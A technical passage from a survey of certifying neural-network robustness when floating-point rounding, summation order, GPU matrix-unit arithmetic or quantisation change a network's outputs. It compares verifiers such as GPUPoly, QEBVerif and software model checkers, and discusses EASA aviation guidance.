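| HIGGS, 1,024 neurons per layer | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

Extending the certificates to cover float32 rounding lowers verified robust accuracy on MNIST by less than a quarter of a percentage point. On CIFAR-10 it removes more than half of the verified robust accuracy, and tightening recovers a little over half of that loss. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network and loses very little.

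The difference arises because rounding errors grow with the length of the input, whereas the drop in the margin that the certifier already allows for, Lε, grows with the radius. A typical CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for the EMNIST network. As a result, the average rounding allowance is 1.09 times Lε on CIFAR-10 but only 0.08 times Lε on the EMNIST network. Adding this allowance therefore hurts certificates at small radii on large images the most.

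Network width also matters, but less. Murray trained HIGGS networks with between 128 and 1,024 neurons per layer. Allowing for rounding with worst-case limits reduced the share of certified inputs by 0.42 percentage points on the narrowest network and 5.93 on the widest. With tightened limits, the reduction was never more than 1.4 points.

The number format has a much larger effect. Every network kept all its certificates in float64, but the certifier issued none in float16. It did not attempt CIFAR-10 in float16, because the first layer has 3,072 inputs and nu is therefore 1.5. The float16 networks may still be robust, since these results show only that a worst-case bound is useless when every addition may round to 11 binary digits.

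Real accelerators often accumulate more accurately than this. El Arar, Filip and colleagues (2025) note in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* that most specialised hardware can add products in a higher precision with little or no loss of performance. Float32 can represent the product of two float16 numbers exactly. If the platform added the 1,000 products from the earlier example in float32 and rounded only the final sum to float16, the error bound would fall from 63 to about 0.055. Murray leaves accumulation in higher precision to future work.

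The method also rejected every false certificate that Murray had found for the original and altered networks. After a one-off calculation for each network, certifying an input took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop.

### Rounding in DeepPoly and GPUPoly

Bound-propagation verifiers can also allow for the network's rounding, as DeepPoly, a form of linear bound propagation, is designed to do. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) describes GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for GPUs. It handles convolutional networks and those with connections that skip layers, whereas Murray's certifier handles only dense layers. GPUPoly verified a 34-layer network with about a million neurons in roughly 34.5 milliseconds.

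GPUPoly replaces every coefficient in the linear bounds with an interval and rounds outward. To cover the network's own rounding, it also widens each term of a sum to the next representable number in each direction. Müller and colleagues report that the resulting certificates hold for every rounding mode and every order of operations, and that these precautions double the memory and more than double the number of operations.

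That claim is too strong. Murray read the source code and found that GPUPoly widens each product by one floating-point step. It also rounds its own sums outward, but makes no other allowance for rounding in the network's additions. Murray assumes that this covers other summation orders, but one step is not always enough. For example, a network might add 2⁵³ and four 1s in float64. A platform that starts with 2⁵³ loses each 1 to rounding and outputs 2⁵³. If the verifier adds the 1s first, its lower limit is higher than that. One step below 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ − 1, and one step below 1 is only about 10⁻¹⁶ lower, so the lower limits add up to slightly less than 2⁵³ + 3. This rounds down to 2⁵³ + 2, which leaves the platform's output outside the interval.

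Rounding errors can build up with every addition, but widening each product once allows for only one rounding step per term. A safer rule widens the neuron's interval in both directions by γₙ₊₁ times the largest sum of absolute products that the neuron can have anywhere in the ball. The index is n + 1 rather than n to include the bias. In the example, where the terms need no multiplication or bias, γ₄ gives a limit just over 4, which covers the actual error of 4. Interval bound propagation with this rule is sound for every summation order if the verifier also rounds its own calculations outward.

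Murray compared the two methods on the five image networks. The comparison is inexact because GPUPoly limits the change to each pixel, whereas Murray's method limits the Euclidean distance. Murray shrank GPUPoly's region to fit inside the Euclidean ball, which gave GPUPoly an easier property to prove. But all the networks were trained for Lipschitz certification, which favours Murray's method.

GPUPoly's own float32 mode does its analysis in float32, which makes its bounds very loose. Murray therefore also built a deliberately generous version that does the analysis in float64 and accounts for float32 rounding in the network's products but not in its additions, so it is not sound for float32 execution. The table compares GPUPoly's verified robust accuracy with Murray's tightened float32 results.

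| Network | GPUPoly, real-number network | GPUPoly, generous float32 version | GPUPoly, own float32 mode | Murray, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09% | 96.73% | 90.46% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43% | 17.49% | 0.02% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26% | 3.00% | 0.02% | 27.52% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46% | 52.13% | 0.00% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54% | 0.69% | 0.00% | 70.06% |

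The CIFAR-10 row is the most informative, because GPUPoly does better than Murray's method there when the network's rounding is ignored. With float32 rounding included, GPUPoly loses more than nine tenths of its result, even in the generous version. Murray attributes this to where each method adds its allowance for rounding. GPUPoly widens every product in a long chain of substitutions, and the widening compounds with the depth and width of the network. Murray's method keeps one error total per layer and subtracts it from the margin at the end. In float64, neither method lost anything.

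### FMIPVerify and two unpublished verifiers

FMIPVerify, which Shifu Yang and colleagues presented in 2024, extends MIPVerify's optimisation approach with intervals that account for floating-point rounding. Optimisation can give tighter answers than bound propagation, but it is slow. According to Murray, the published tests ran networks about a tenth the size of Murray's on MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels. Murray's smallest network has 216,000 parameters.

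Less is known about FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, two verifiers that the University of Szeged group had not yet published in February 2026. Szász reports that they were the only verifiers tested that could bound the errors exploited by the group's platform-dependent networks. The announcement doesn't describe the algorithm or give network sizes or running times, so readers can't judge whether the new bounds are tighter than those from γₙ or how many ordinary images they would certify.

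### Platforms outside the error model

A certificate of this kind covers every summation order but not every way of computing a layer. The proof assumes that the platform multiplies the original weights by the original inputs, adds the products, and rounds each result to the nearest representable number. If a platform always rounds up or always rounds down, doubling the unit roundoff u is enough to cover it.

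Winograd's method does not satisfy the assumption. It multiplies sums and differences of inputs by sums and differences of weights. These products don't appear in the original dot product and can be much larger than the ones that do, so an error bound based on the original products doesn't apply. The same is true of the Fourier method, which also introduces rounded sines and cosines. A developer who extended Murray's certifier to convolutions would need to analyze the error of each method separately or prevent the platform from using them. Murray expects the existing theory to cover direct convolution, given a suitable upper bound on the spectral norm.

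Murray also excludes hardware-specific GPU programs, reduced-precision accelerators and fused operators, which combine several steps of the network in one program. If a GPU runs a float32 network in the mode that shortens both factors of a product to 11 binary digits, the product can change by about one part in a thousand, roughly 16,000 times the error that the float32 model allows for one multiplication. The developer would have to turn this mode off or compute a new deviation bound for it.

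The theory does not cover smooth activation functions such as tanh, because their implementations round. It also does not cover connections that add an earlier layer's values to a later one. Murray expects each to require only one more term in the error calculation.

Another exception arises when a platform saves time by replacing numbers very close to zero with zero, instead of representing them with fewer significant digits as standard arithmetic does. Murray found that TensorFlow, a popular library, makes this replacement in float32 and float64 and offers no supported way to turn it off, so the experiments ran the networks through a different library.

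To cover such platforms, the certifier must use larger constants for results near zero. In float32 the possible error per operation rises from 2⁻¹⁵⁰ to 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸, and now applies to additions as well as multiplications. The platform may also replace tiny input values with zero, so D₀ is no longer exactly zero. These changes barely affect the number of certificates, and a certificate with the larger constants is valid on both kinds of platform. Rocq has not checked this part of the proof.

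### Smaller limits from probability and measurement

Worst-case limits assume that every rounding error pushes the result in the same direction, but in practice many errors cancel. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, derive both worst-case and probabilistic limits for a whole network. They first prove that the computed output equals the output of a network with slightly different weights run in exact arithmetic. In the worst case, the relative change to each weight is about nu, plus a term for the activation function.

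If the rounding errors average zero and earlier errors don't help predict later ones, the main term of the error bound falls from n·u to λ√n·u, where λ sets the confidence level. For any one sum, the smaller bound fails with probability at most 2exp(−λ²/2). For a network, this figure must be multiplied by the number of weights.

Beuzeville and colleagues tested the limits on two networks trained on Fashion MNIST, using ten images at each stage of training. The probabilistic limits followed the measured errors much more closely than the worst-case ones. But the experiments used λ = 1, for which the formula guarantees nothing, because its bound on the probability of failure, 2exp(−1/2), is greater than 1. For their fully connected network, which has 897,000 weights, setting λ = 7 reduces the chance of failure to about 1 in 25,000, but the limit for a sum of 1,000 terms is then only about 4.5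 times smaller than the worst-case one.

A further result removes the dependence on n if the weights behave like independent random numbers with an average of zero. Many trained networks may meet this condition, but the result does not protect against a supplier who chooses weights to produce large rounding errors.

The assumption about rounding errors is also a problem, because ordinary rounding is not random and its errors can all go the same way, as they do when a platform repeatedly adds 1 to 2⁵³. Even if a limit holds for nearly every input, an attacker can look for the exceptions. *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis* (Connolly, Higham and Mary) proves that the assumption holds for stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities that depend on the distance to each neighbour. On such hardware the limit could support a weaker certificate.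 For any input in the ball that the attacker chooses before the platform draws its random numbers, the answer would be correct with at least a stated probability.

Measured limits are smaller still. The TAO system of Yao and colleagues uses worst-case limits that, like γₙ, hold for any summation order. It avoids the growth of errors through the layers by settling disputes about a single operation whose inputs both sides accept. The researchers also simulated a dishonest provider who altered intermediate results while staying within the permitted error. With worst-case limits alone, up to 2.4% of these attacks changed the output of the language model Qwen3-8B. None succeeded against limits measured on four types of GPU, but measured limits cannot support a certificate, as noted earlier.

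Using more precise arithmetic for the neurons most prone to rounding error could reduce the proved limits. El Arar and colleagues show that each neuron's relative error depends on its condition number, which is the sum of the products' absolute values divided by the absolute value of their sum. If the absolute values add up to 100 but the products cancel to leave 0.5, the condition number is 200, and the relative error can be 200 times as large as it would be without cancellation. The activation function has its own condition number, which multiplies this one.

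Their algorithm computes a layer in low precision, estimates these numbers from the result, and recomputes only the most sensitive neurons in higher precision. On networks for MNIST and Fashion MNIST, this was often much more accurate than low precision and took much less computation than using high precision throughout. However, the estimates apply to one input at a time, and somewhere in a certified ball a neuron's sum may be exactly zero, which makes its condition number infinite. A certifier could still use the idea by choosing in advance which neurons to compute in higher precision and giving each neuron its own γₙ in the absolute error limit.

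## Certifying the exact program on its target processor

Murray's error limits cover every summation order, but no certificates remain when they are applied in float16, and they do not cover Winograd's method or matrix units that reduce the precision of their inputs. A developer who knows exactly which program will run can instead prove the certificate for that program, including its rounding. The certificate then holds on every processor where the program returns the same bits.

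### What bit-identical execution requires

A network is a sequence of operations. If each operation returns the same bits on two processors for every input in the ball, the network computes the same function there on both, and even a certificate with a tiny margin carries over.

The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic makes such certification more feasible because it specifies the exact result of each addition and multiplication. A ReLU network made of dense layers needs only those two operations and comparisons. If a program performs them in a fixed sequence, with the same rounding rule and the same treatment of tiny numbers, every processor that follows the standard returns the same bits.

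Fast software rarely keeps to one sequence. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, list many ways in which it can vary. To rule them out, a developer has to fix at least the following:

- the algorithm for each layer and the order in which it adds terms
- the batch size and the number of cores, if the software uses them to choose the order
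- any merging of layers, such as a convolution with the normalisation step after it
- the compiler and its settings, because the C language allows compilers to fuse a multiplication with an addition
- the mathematical library, if the network uses functions such as the exponential

Developers usually pass networks between tools as ONNX files, which contain the weights and layers but not the order of the arithmetic. Cordeiro and colleagues write that PyTorch and Keras let users fix the choice of algorithm, but ONNX Runtime, the reference program in VNN-COMP, does not.

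A framework's "deterministic" setting makes results repeatable on one machine, but it does not guarantee the same results on another, because part of the summation order can be built into the chip.

NVIDIA's Ampere and Hopper GPUs can return different results for the same sum. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Hawkeye* how the GPUs' matrix units add sixteen products to a running total. Ampere adds the first eight products to the total, then the other eight. Hopper adds all sixteen at once. If the first two products are 1,048,576 and −1,048,576, the ninth is about 0.001, and everything else is zero, then by the rules they recovered, Ampere cancels the large products in its first step and returns 0.001. Hopper aligns all the products with the largest one, which cuts off the small product's digits, and returns 0. Each GPU gives its own answer every time, so both pass any test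 of determinism.

### Which settings change the bits

*How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI governance* reports experiments with dozens of ways to run AI models on GPUs. In nearly all cases, repeating a run with the same settings gave the same bits. The table shows what happened when one setting changed and the hardware stayed the same.

| Setting changed | Effect on the bits |
|---|---|
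| Batch size while the model reads its prompts | none |
| Several streams of work running on the GPU at once | none |
| Number of GPUs, with each holding whole layers | none |
| Batch size while the model generates text | changed |
| Algorithm for attention, the step that relates tokens to one another | changed |
| Version of CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform | changed if the update replaced the GPU programs |
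| Splitting of each layer across several GPUs | changed |

The arithmetic explains two of these results. Moving a whole layer to another GPU of the same type leaves its sums intact, but splitting a layer across GPUs can break each sum into parts. The result in the first row may not hold for a different model or library version, because libraries can choose the summation order based on matrix shape.

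The purpose of the experiments was to use the differences as fingerprints for checking what an AI data centre is running. For certification, they provide only a rough list of settings to freeze.

### Reproducing a GPU's matrix units on a CPU

If two chips add in different orders, a developer can still get the same bits from both by writing software for one that imitates the other. Badash and colleagues did this for NVIDIA's matrix units, so that an auditor with an ordinary CPU could check work done on a GPU. The units' arithmetic is undocumented, so they had to infer it from the results of chosen inputs.

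To find the order of addition, the researchers picked a subset of the numbers to be added and gave its members values of 2²⁰ and −2²⁰ that cancel. They set every other number to 2⁻²⁰, which is lost when added to either large value. They then repeated the calculation with the subset set to zero. If the results matched, the large numbers had cancelled before any small number was added to them, so the processor must add that subset separately. The researchers tried every possible subset. On Ampere, the only such group with more than one member consisted of the running total and the first eight products.

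Another test added 1, −1 and a small third product. With float16 inputs on Ampere, the sum kept a third product of 2⁻²⁴ but lost one of 2⁻²⁵. It also lost a product equal to three quarters of 2⁻²⁴, which rounding to the nearest value would have turned into 2⁻²⁴. This confirms that the matrix unit cuts off extra digits. Hopper does the same but keeps one more binary digit. Further tests examined very small inputs and results too large for float32. With bfloat16 inputs, a total can exceed float32's range partway through a group, but it becomes infinite if it is still too large at the end of the group.

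The researchers turned these rules into simulators for three generations of GPU (Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace) and for float16, bfloat16 and an 8-bit floating-point format. They compared the simulators with real GPUs on 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices, and every bit matched. On an Apple M4 Pro, the simulators took between 41 and 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. That is fast enough for an auditor who repeats a calculation once, but too slow for a service that classifies images all day.

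Knowing which GPU did the work is enough for an auditor to check a single matrix instruction but not a whole network, although Badash and colleagues say it is all an auditor needs to know. Their tests used small programs that call the instruction directly, whereas deployed networks use libraries that also decide how to chain many such instructions together. Their simulators do not cover convolutions, attention or other manufacturers' chips, and the researchers have not yet built the simulators into a complete model.

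Random matrices can also miss rare cases, and one of the paper's examples seems to conflict with its conclusions. In that example, the same four products sum to 0.0020 on an A100, an Ampere GPU, and to 0 on an L40S, an Ada Lovelace GPU. The paper later concludes that the two generations add in the same way, and the rules it recovered give 0 for both.

The rules may be more useful to verifiers than the simulators are. A simulator runs one input at a time, and a ball contains far too many inputs to run, but a verifier can use the rules to calculate bounds for the whole ball. It cannot simply apply the usual interval method in the GPU's order of operations, because that method relies on rounding never reversing the order of two numbers, and adding several numbers at once can reverse it.

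Rounding in hardware can make a sum smaller when one of its terms grows. For example, a hypothetical adder might align all terms with the largest one, keep three significant digits and cut off the rest. When it adds 9.99 and eight terms of 0.02, it keeps hundredths, gets 10.15 and shortens this to 10.1. If the first term rises to 10.0, the adder keeps only tenths, so the eight small terms are lost and the result falls to 10.0.

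Suppose a verifier knows only that the first term lies between 9.99 and 10.0. It adds the lower limits to get 10.15 and rounds down to 10.1, so its range excludes a result the unit can return. The rules recovered for Ampere and Hopper permit the same reversal in binary. A sound verifier can correct for this by lowering its lower limit and raising its upper limit by one unit of the last digit kept for each term in the group, plus one more for the final shortening. Badash and colleagues did not attempt this correction, and it is only as reliable as the recovered rules.

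### From the verified network to the running program

Cordeiro and colleagues use "implementation gap" for the difference between the network that a verifier analyses and the program that people run. A developer typically converts a trained network to ONNX and verifies that version, but runs the original or another conversion. Most publications assume without argument that the guarantee also applies to the program. ONNX itself is loosely specified. Its documentation describes convolution in a single sentence and leaves further details of some operations to libraries such as PyTorch. A working group is preparing a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

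Counterexamples found by real-number verifiers can also fail in the implemented program. Manino and colleagues converted VNN-COMP networks to C and reran the verifiers' counterexamples for 208 false properties. For two of the properties, none of the counterexamples worked in the C version.

One way to close the gap is to verify the C program itself. Manino and colleagues used two existing converters, onnx2c and keras2c, which were written for microcontrollers. Each turns a network into plain C code, so the source fixes the order of the additions. The researchers then wrote a short main program for each property to be checked:

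1. Declare the inputs as arbitrary float32 numbers.
2. Assume that they satisfy the property's input condition. For a robustness certificate, this would be that they lie in the ball.
3. Run the network on them.
4. Call an error function if the outputs violate the required condition.

A software verifier then tries to prove that no input can reach the error function. These tools were built to find bugs in ordinary programs such as device drivers. They model float32 rounding as the C program performs it, so a correct proof needs no separate allowance for rounding or summation order.

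Current verifiers are not yet good enough to make this practical. Manino and colleagues assembled 912 test problems, ranging from single mathematical functions to complete networks, and knew most of the answers in advance. They ran eight verifiers on these problems, allowing 15 minutes of processor time for each. On average, a verifier returned a correct answer for 11% of the problems, an incorrect answer for 3%, and no answer for the rest.

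| Verifier | True properties proved, of 450 | False properties wrongly declared true, of 462 | False properties correctly rejected, of 462 | True properties wrongly rejected, of 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBMC | 76 | 0 | 86 | 0 |
| CBMC | 66 | 0 | 305 | 121 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 0 | 71 | 82 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| CPAChecker | 18 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| 2LS | 12 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 0 | 27 | 12 |
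| DIVINE | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The first two columns of numbers matter most for certification, since a tool can produce a false certificate only by wrongly declaring a property true. PeSCo made ten of these errors. Most of the other errors were false alarms, which would deprive a developer of some certificates but would not make the remaining ones unsafe. But the best tool proved only 17% of the true properties, and many of those concerned single functions or layers.

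The benchmark's largest network has the 170,000 parameters mentioned earlier, but the tools could not reliably handle networks of that size. It encodes a large logical formula, and among networks that encode formulas, ESBMC solved none with more than about 700 parameters. ESBMC also solved 16 of 108 problems on networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant. Once the layers were wider than four neurons, it found counterexamples but never proved a property. Of the 296 problems based on small control networks from VNN-COMP, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven tools solved none.

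Progress has been uneven. The 2024 version of ESBMC solved 162 of the problems with no errors. The 2025 version solved 231 but gave ten wrong answers. The 2026 version gave no wrong answers but solved only 114.

The C standard leaves the exact results of mathematical functions such as tanh to the library, so a proof about a network that uses them also depends on which library the verifier assumes. When Manino and colleagues supplied explicit code for the functions, CBMC and Pinaka made far fewer mistakes, but most of the tools that had been solving these verification problems answered fewer of them.

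A proof about C source code also doesn't cover the compiled program, which computes something different if the compiler fuses operations or reorders sums. The developer must turn these optimisations off or verify the compiled program. This is reasonable to ask for a microcontroller with one core and a simple compiler, but the program that runs on a GPU bears little resemblance to the plain C loops that the converters generate.

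### TorchLean

Another approach is to write the network in a language that can both run it and prove theorems about it. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that does this in Lean, a programming language with a built-in checker for mathematical proofs. A developer defines the layers much as in PyTorch. TorchLean can then turn the definition into a graph of operations, which it uses to run the network, calculate gradients and compute bounds.

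The graph has a precise meaning for each kind of value it is evaluated on. Real numbers give the exact network, TorchLean's model of float32 gives a network that rounds, and intervals and linear bounds give the quantities needed for certificates. Since all of these come from one definition, no export step can alter the layers or weights between the proof and the program. Outside verifiers can still do the computationally heavy search for bounds, but Lean checks their results against the graph before accepting them.

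This protection does not extend to GPUs. TorchLean can run networks on NVIDIA GPUs, but it treats the GPU programs as declared, unverified components. A theorem about the float32 graph applies to a GPU run only if those programs return the results given by the float32 model, and the evidence from matrix units shows that they may not. TorchLean also proves that the formula for FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention in blocks, equals the standard definition, but this does not rule out rounding differences.

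TorchLean improves on the usual workflow by showing developers which assumptions remain unproved. It may also be more promising for larger networks, because it checks bounds instead of using a general software verifier to search through every bit of the program. George and colleagues list worked examples for robustness and control, but no one has used the system to certify a large classifier as a particular GPU executes it.

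### What competitions and regulators require

Verification competitions have had to decide which program counts when two machines disagree. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that some counterexamples violated a property on the machine that found them but not on the organisers' machine, a problem the organisers had not noticed in earlier years. The organisers recomputed the outputs with ONNX Runtime instead of using the ones that tools submitted with their counterexamples.

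They then published two rankings. In the official one, a counterexample was valid only if the recomputed scores violated the property exactly. The other allowed an error of 10⁻⁶, which swapped the tools in fifth and sixth place. A tool lost 150 points for a wrong answer and earned 10 for a correct one, so a single disputed counterexample could cancel out the points from fifteen solved problems.

For 2026, Ladner and colleagues adopted the reference software and tolerance described earlier, and also required the input to lie exactly within the permitted region. Otherwise, a tool could refute a true property with an input slightly outside that region. The tolerance of 10⁻⁴ remains somewhat arbitrary because its meaning depends on the scale of a network's scores.

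Aviation guidance focuses more on the target machine. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the trained model from the "inference model", the version prepared for the equipment that will run it. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to verify the stability and robustness of the inference model. Stability means that small fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise, do not disrupt the output, which is close to what a robustness certificate guarantees. EASA uses "robustness" to refer to behavior in adverse conditions such as snow or fog.

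EASA also asks for tests with the machine-learning component installed on the target platform, and then with the component connected to its subsystem and sensors. A certificate for the real-number network would not replace these tests, or the tests the certificate, because they address different risks. An applicant who wants to rely on a certificate still has to show that it applies to the program that passed the tests.

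When a developer buys an inference model that the supplier has already verified on some platform, EASA waives the objectives for converting the model. The objectives for verifying the inference model's stability, robustness and behaviour within the component still apply.

EASA has also studied mathematical proof as evidence in *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a project with Collins Aerospace that investigated how formal methods could help assure machine-learning systems, particularly neural networks. In a related problem that Collins Aerospace contributed to the VNN-COMP competition, verifiers check networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. The competition supplies those networks as ONNX files, so a proof about them does not cover the program that runs on the target processor.

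The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly preparing a more formal aviation standard, which is nearly finished. It is known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, after a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, lists the standard as still a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting material is due in June 2027.

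The standard's first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment. It also excludes software at levels A and B, the two most safety-critical on aviation's scale, which runs from A (failure could be catastrophic) to E (failure would have no effect on safety). The 2025 draft treated graphics processors and other supporting parts as "random hardware". If this means that engineers should model faults in these parts as random events, it does not suit rounding differences, which recur whenever the same program runs on the same input.

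### After an update

A proof tied to one program may not cover later versions of it. EASA's concept paper lists a move to a new inference platform as a separate type of change from a new use or a newer training framework. After such a move, the applicant does not need to collect or label new data, but must revisit the architecture and the requirements that follow from it, and verify the component's requirements again.

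The proof remains valid after an update that leaves the processor, machine code and settings unchanged, because the program still computes the same function. Developers of aircraft equipment can ensure this because they control when software changes. EASA also expects them to record versions, control changes and be able to reproduce earlier results. Customers of a cloud service often cannot prevent such changes, since the provider may replace a driver or assign a different GPU. A GPU driver can translate programs into machine instructions, so the arithmetic may change even when the customer's files stay the same.

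When the machine code changes, the developer can try to prove that the old and new versions always return the same bits. This is difficult even for small calculations. Manino and colleagues cite earlier work in which software verifiers could not prove two matrix multiplication algorithms equivalent for inputs larger than 10 by 10 by 10. Running both versions on many inputs is much easier, but it cannot prove that they always agree. If any outputs differ, the developer needs a new argument.

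The remaining option is to rerun the verifier for every certified input. If each of 9,500 test images took 15 minutes, the limit in the C benchmark, this would take about 99 days of processor time. A company that supports three processors and four library versions might have to do this for twelve programs. Certificates based on a deviation bound avoid this repetition as long as each new platform satisfies the same error model. A developer can therefore reserve proofs of the exact program for inputs whose margins are too small for such a bound, or for small networks on equipment that rarely changes.

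## Moving a certified network to lower precision or integer arithmetic

Phones, cars and embedded devices often run networks in 8-bit integers, which take less energy and memory than floating-point numbers. Converting a network to such a format, called quantisation, rounds its weights. The quantised network is therefore a different function even in exact arithmetic, whereas two GPUs that add in different orders still approximate the same real-number network. A certificate for the original network doesn't cover the quantised one. Murray's deviation bounds don't extend the certificate either, because they apply only when the platform uses the original weights.

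### How quantisation maps numbers to integers

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, describe the usual rule. The developer chooses a scale s and an offset p, and each number x becomes the integer

x_q = clamp(round(x/s) + p)

The clamp replaces any result outside the available range with the nearest end of the range, which for unsigned 8-bit integers runs from 0 to 255. The integer stands for the value s(x_q − p). With s = 0.1 and p = 10, the rule gives:

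| Number | 8-bit integer | Value it stands for | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 47 | 3.7 | 0 |
| 3.75 | 48 | 3.8 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 255 | 24.5 | 5.5 |

The conversion tool rounds the weights once. The device rounds the activations, which are the values passed between layers, every time the network runs.

Quantization errors are much larger than those from summation order. If a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, neighbouring 8-bit values are about 0.008 apart, so rounding can move each weight by about 0.004. For a neuron with 784 inputs between 0 and 1, the sum could move by about 3 in the worst case. Float32 rounding could move the same sum by at most about 0.04.

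If the device quantises only the weights, the developer can certify the network with rounded weights as a new network in the usual way. Quantised activations are harder because each neuron's output then rises in steps, so an 8-bit ReLU neuron has 2⁸ linear pieces instead of two. Converting a network from float32 to float16 usually rounds the weights too, which adds to the float16 rounding errors that already left Murray with no certificates.

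### Robustness at one width and another

*How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2019) showed that neither robustness nor its absence necessarily carries over from one bit width to a larger one, or from real arithmetic to a quantized network, even at a large bit width. For example, a network that is robust at 6 bits may not be robust at 8.

Their example is a network of seven neurons whose weights are exact even with one binary digit after the point, so only the activations round. One path through it starts from 1/2, multiplies by 3/2, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 3/2 again. The exact answer is 3/8. If the device cuts each result down to a fixed number of fractional bits, the answers are:

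| Fractional bits | After the first multiplication | After the subtraction | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The result falls and then rises as fractional bits are removed, so a competing score can exceed it with two bits but not with one or three. The complete network is robust around one input with one or three fractional bits but not with two, and around another input only with two.

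Giacobbe and colleagues then tested an MNIST classifier with 890 neurons, including the 784 inputs. They compared its robustness in real arithmetic, which they checked with the verifier Reluplex, with its robustness at widths of 6 to 10 bits. For the lower-precision versions, they used their own method, in which they translate the integer operations into a logical formula and use a solver to check whether any image in the ball is classified differently. Every check finished for 244 test images, with radii of one or two brightness levels per pixel. The table gives the number of these images in each group.

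| Bits | Robust in both | Robust only in real arithmetic | Robust only when quantised | Robust in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 162 | 61 | 8 | 13 |
| 7 | 207 | 16 | 4 | 17 |
| 8 | 216 | 7 | 1 | 20 |
| 9 | 222 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 10 | 222 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

Of the 223 real-number certificates, about 27% were false at 6 bits and 3% at 8 bits. Much of the failure at 6 bits was an ordinary loss of accuracy, since that network classified only 73.4% of the unaltered images correctly. At 9 and 10 bits, the results disagreed on only one image in each direction. This is weak evidence, because Reluplex reported numerical instability on a larger network and could have been wrong about a borderline case. But some images were robust at 7 bits and vulnerable at both 9 and 10, and that comparison doesn't depend on Reluplex.

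The radii were tiny and the network small, so the percentages are weak evidence about other classifiers. A developer who quantises a certified network needs either a new certificate for the quantised version or a proof that connects that version to the original.

### Bounding the difference over a region

The transfer condition still works after quantisation if the limit on the change in margin, Δ, includes the effect of the new weights. A simple way to find such a limit is to compute the range of each network's scores over the ball and subtract one range from the other, but the result is usually far too loose. If a score lies between 2 and 5 in both networks, subtraction allows a difference of up to 3, even if the networks are identical.

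Differential verification instead tracks the difference between two networks from layer to layer. Paulsen and colleagues introduced the approach in 2020 for networks with the same structure. According to *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022), it can handle rounded weights but not rounded activations. Leaving out the activations can understate the error. In a small 4-bit example, the largest error over the region was 0.067 with both weights and activations quantised, compared with 0.044 with only the weights quantised.

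QEBVerif, a tool by Zhang, Song and Sun, checks whether a network's outputs stay within a required bound of the original after its weights and activations are quantised. It first computes limits on the difference at every neuron. If these don't prove the bound, it turns the question into an optimisation problem and solves it with Gurobi. They tested it on networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons, using 4 to 10 bits for the weights and activations.

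The benefit of tracking the difference depended strongly on the bit width. On an aircraft collision-avoidance network at 10 bits and the smallest radius, the layer-by-layer analysis proved all 25 bounds, in about a second each, while subtracting ranges proved none. At 4 bits, subtraction proved 15, and the more elaborate of QEBVerif's two analyses proved none. That analysis also proved fewer bounds on larger networks. On 4-bit MNIST networks, it proved 88 of 150 with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, but only 1 of 150 with four layers of 1,024.

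These results don't directly transfer certificates. For classifiers, QEBVerif checks how much the original and quantized networks differ only in the predicted class's score, and a competitor's score may also rise. To transfer a certificate, a developer would have to bound the change in every class's score and apply the 2η rule, or bound the margins themselves. QEBVerif treats the original network as a real-number function, so it connects a real-number certificate to the integer network. The method is sound in theory, but the tool calculates in float32 and relies on Gurobi, whose rounding has led other verifiers to issue false certificates.

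*Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks* (Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues, 2023) presents Aster, a tool that starts from the error a developer will accept and assigns each operation enough bits to stay within that limit. Aster uses fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed position for the binary point. For example, an input between −0.6 and 9.55 needs five bits for its sign and whole part, so a 32-bit word leaves 27 for the fraction, and cutting off further digits causes an error of at most 2⁻²⁷. Aster tracks such errors through the network and also proves that no value overflows.

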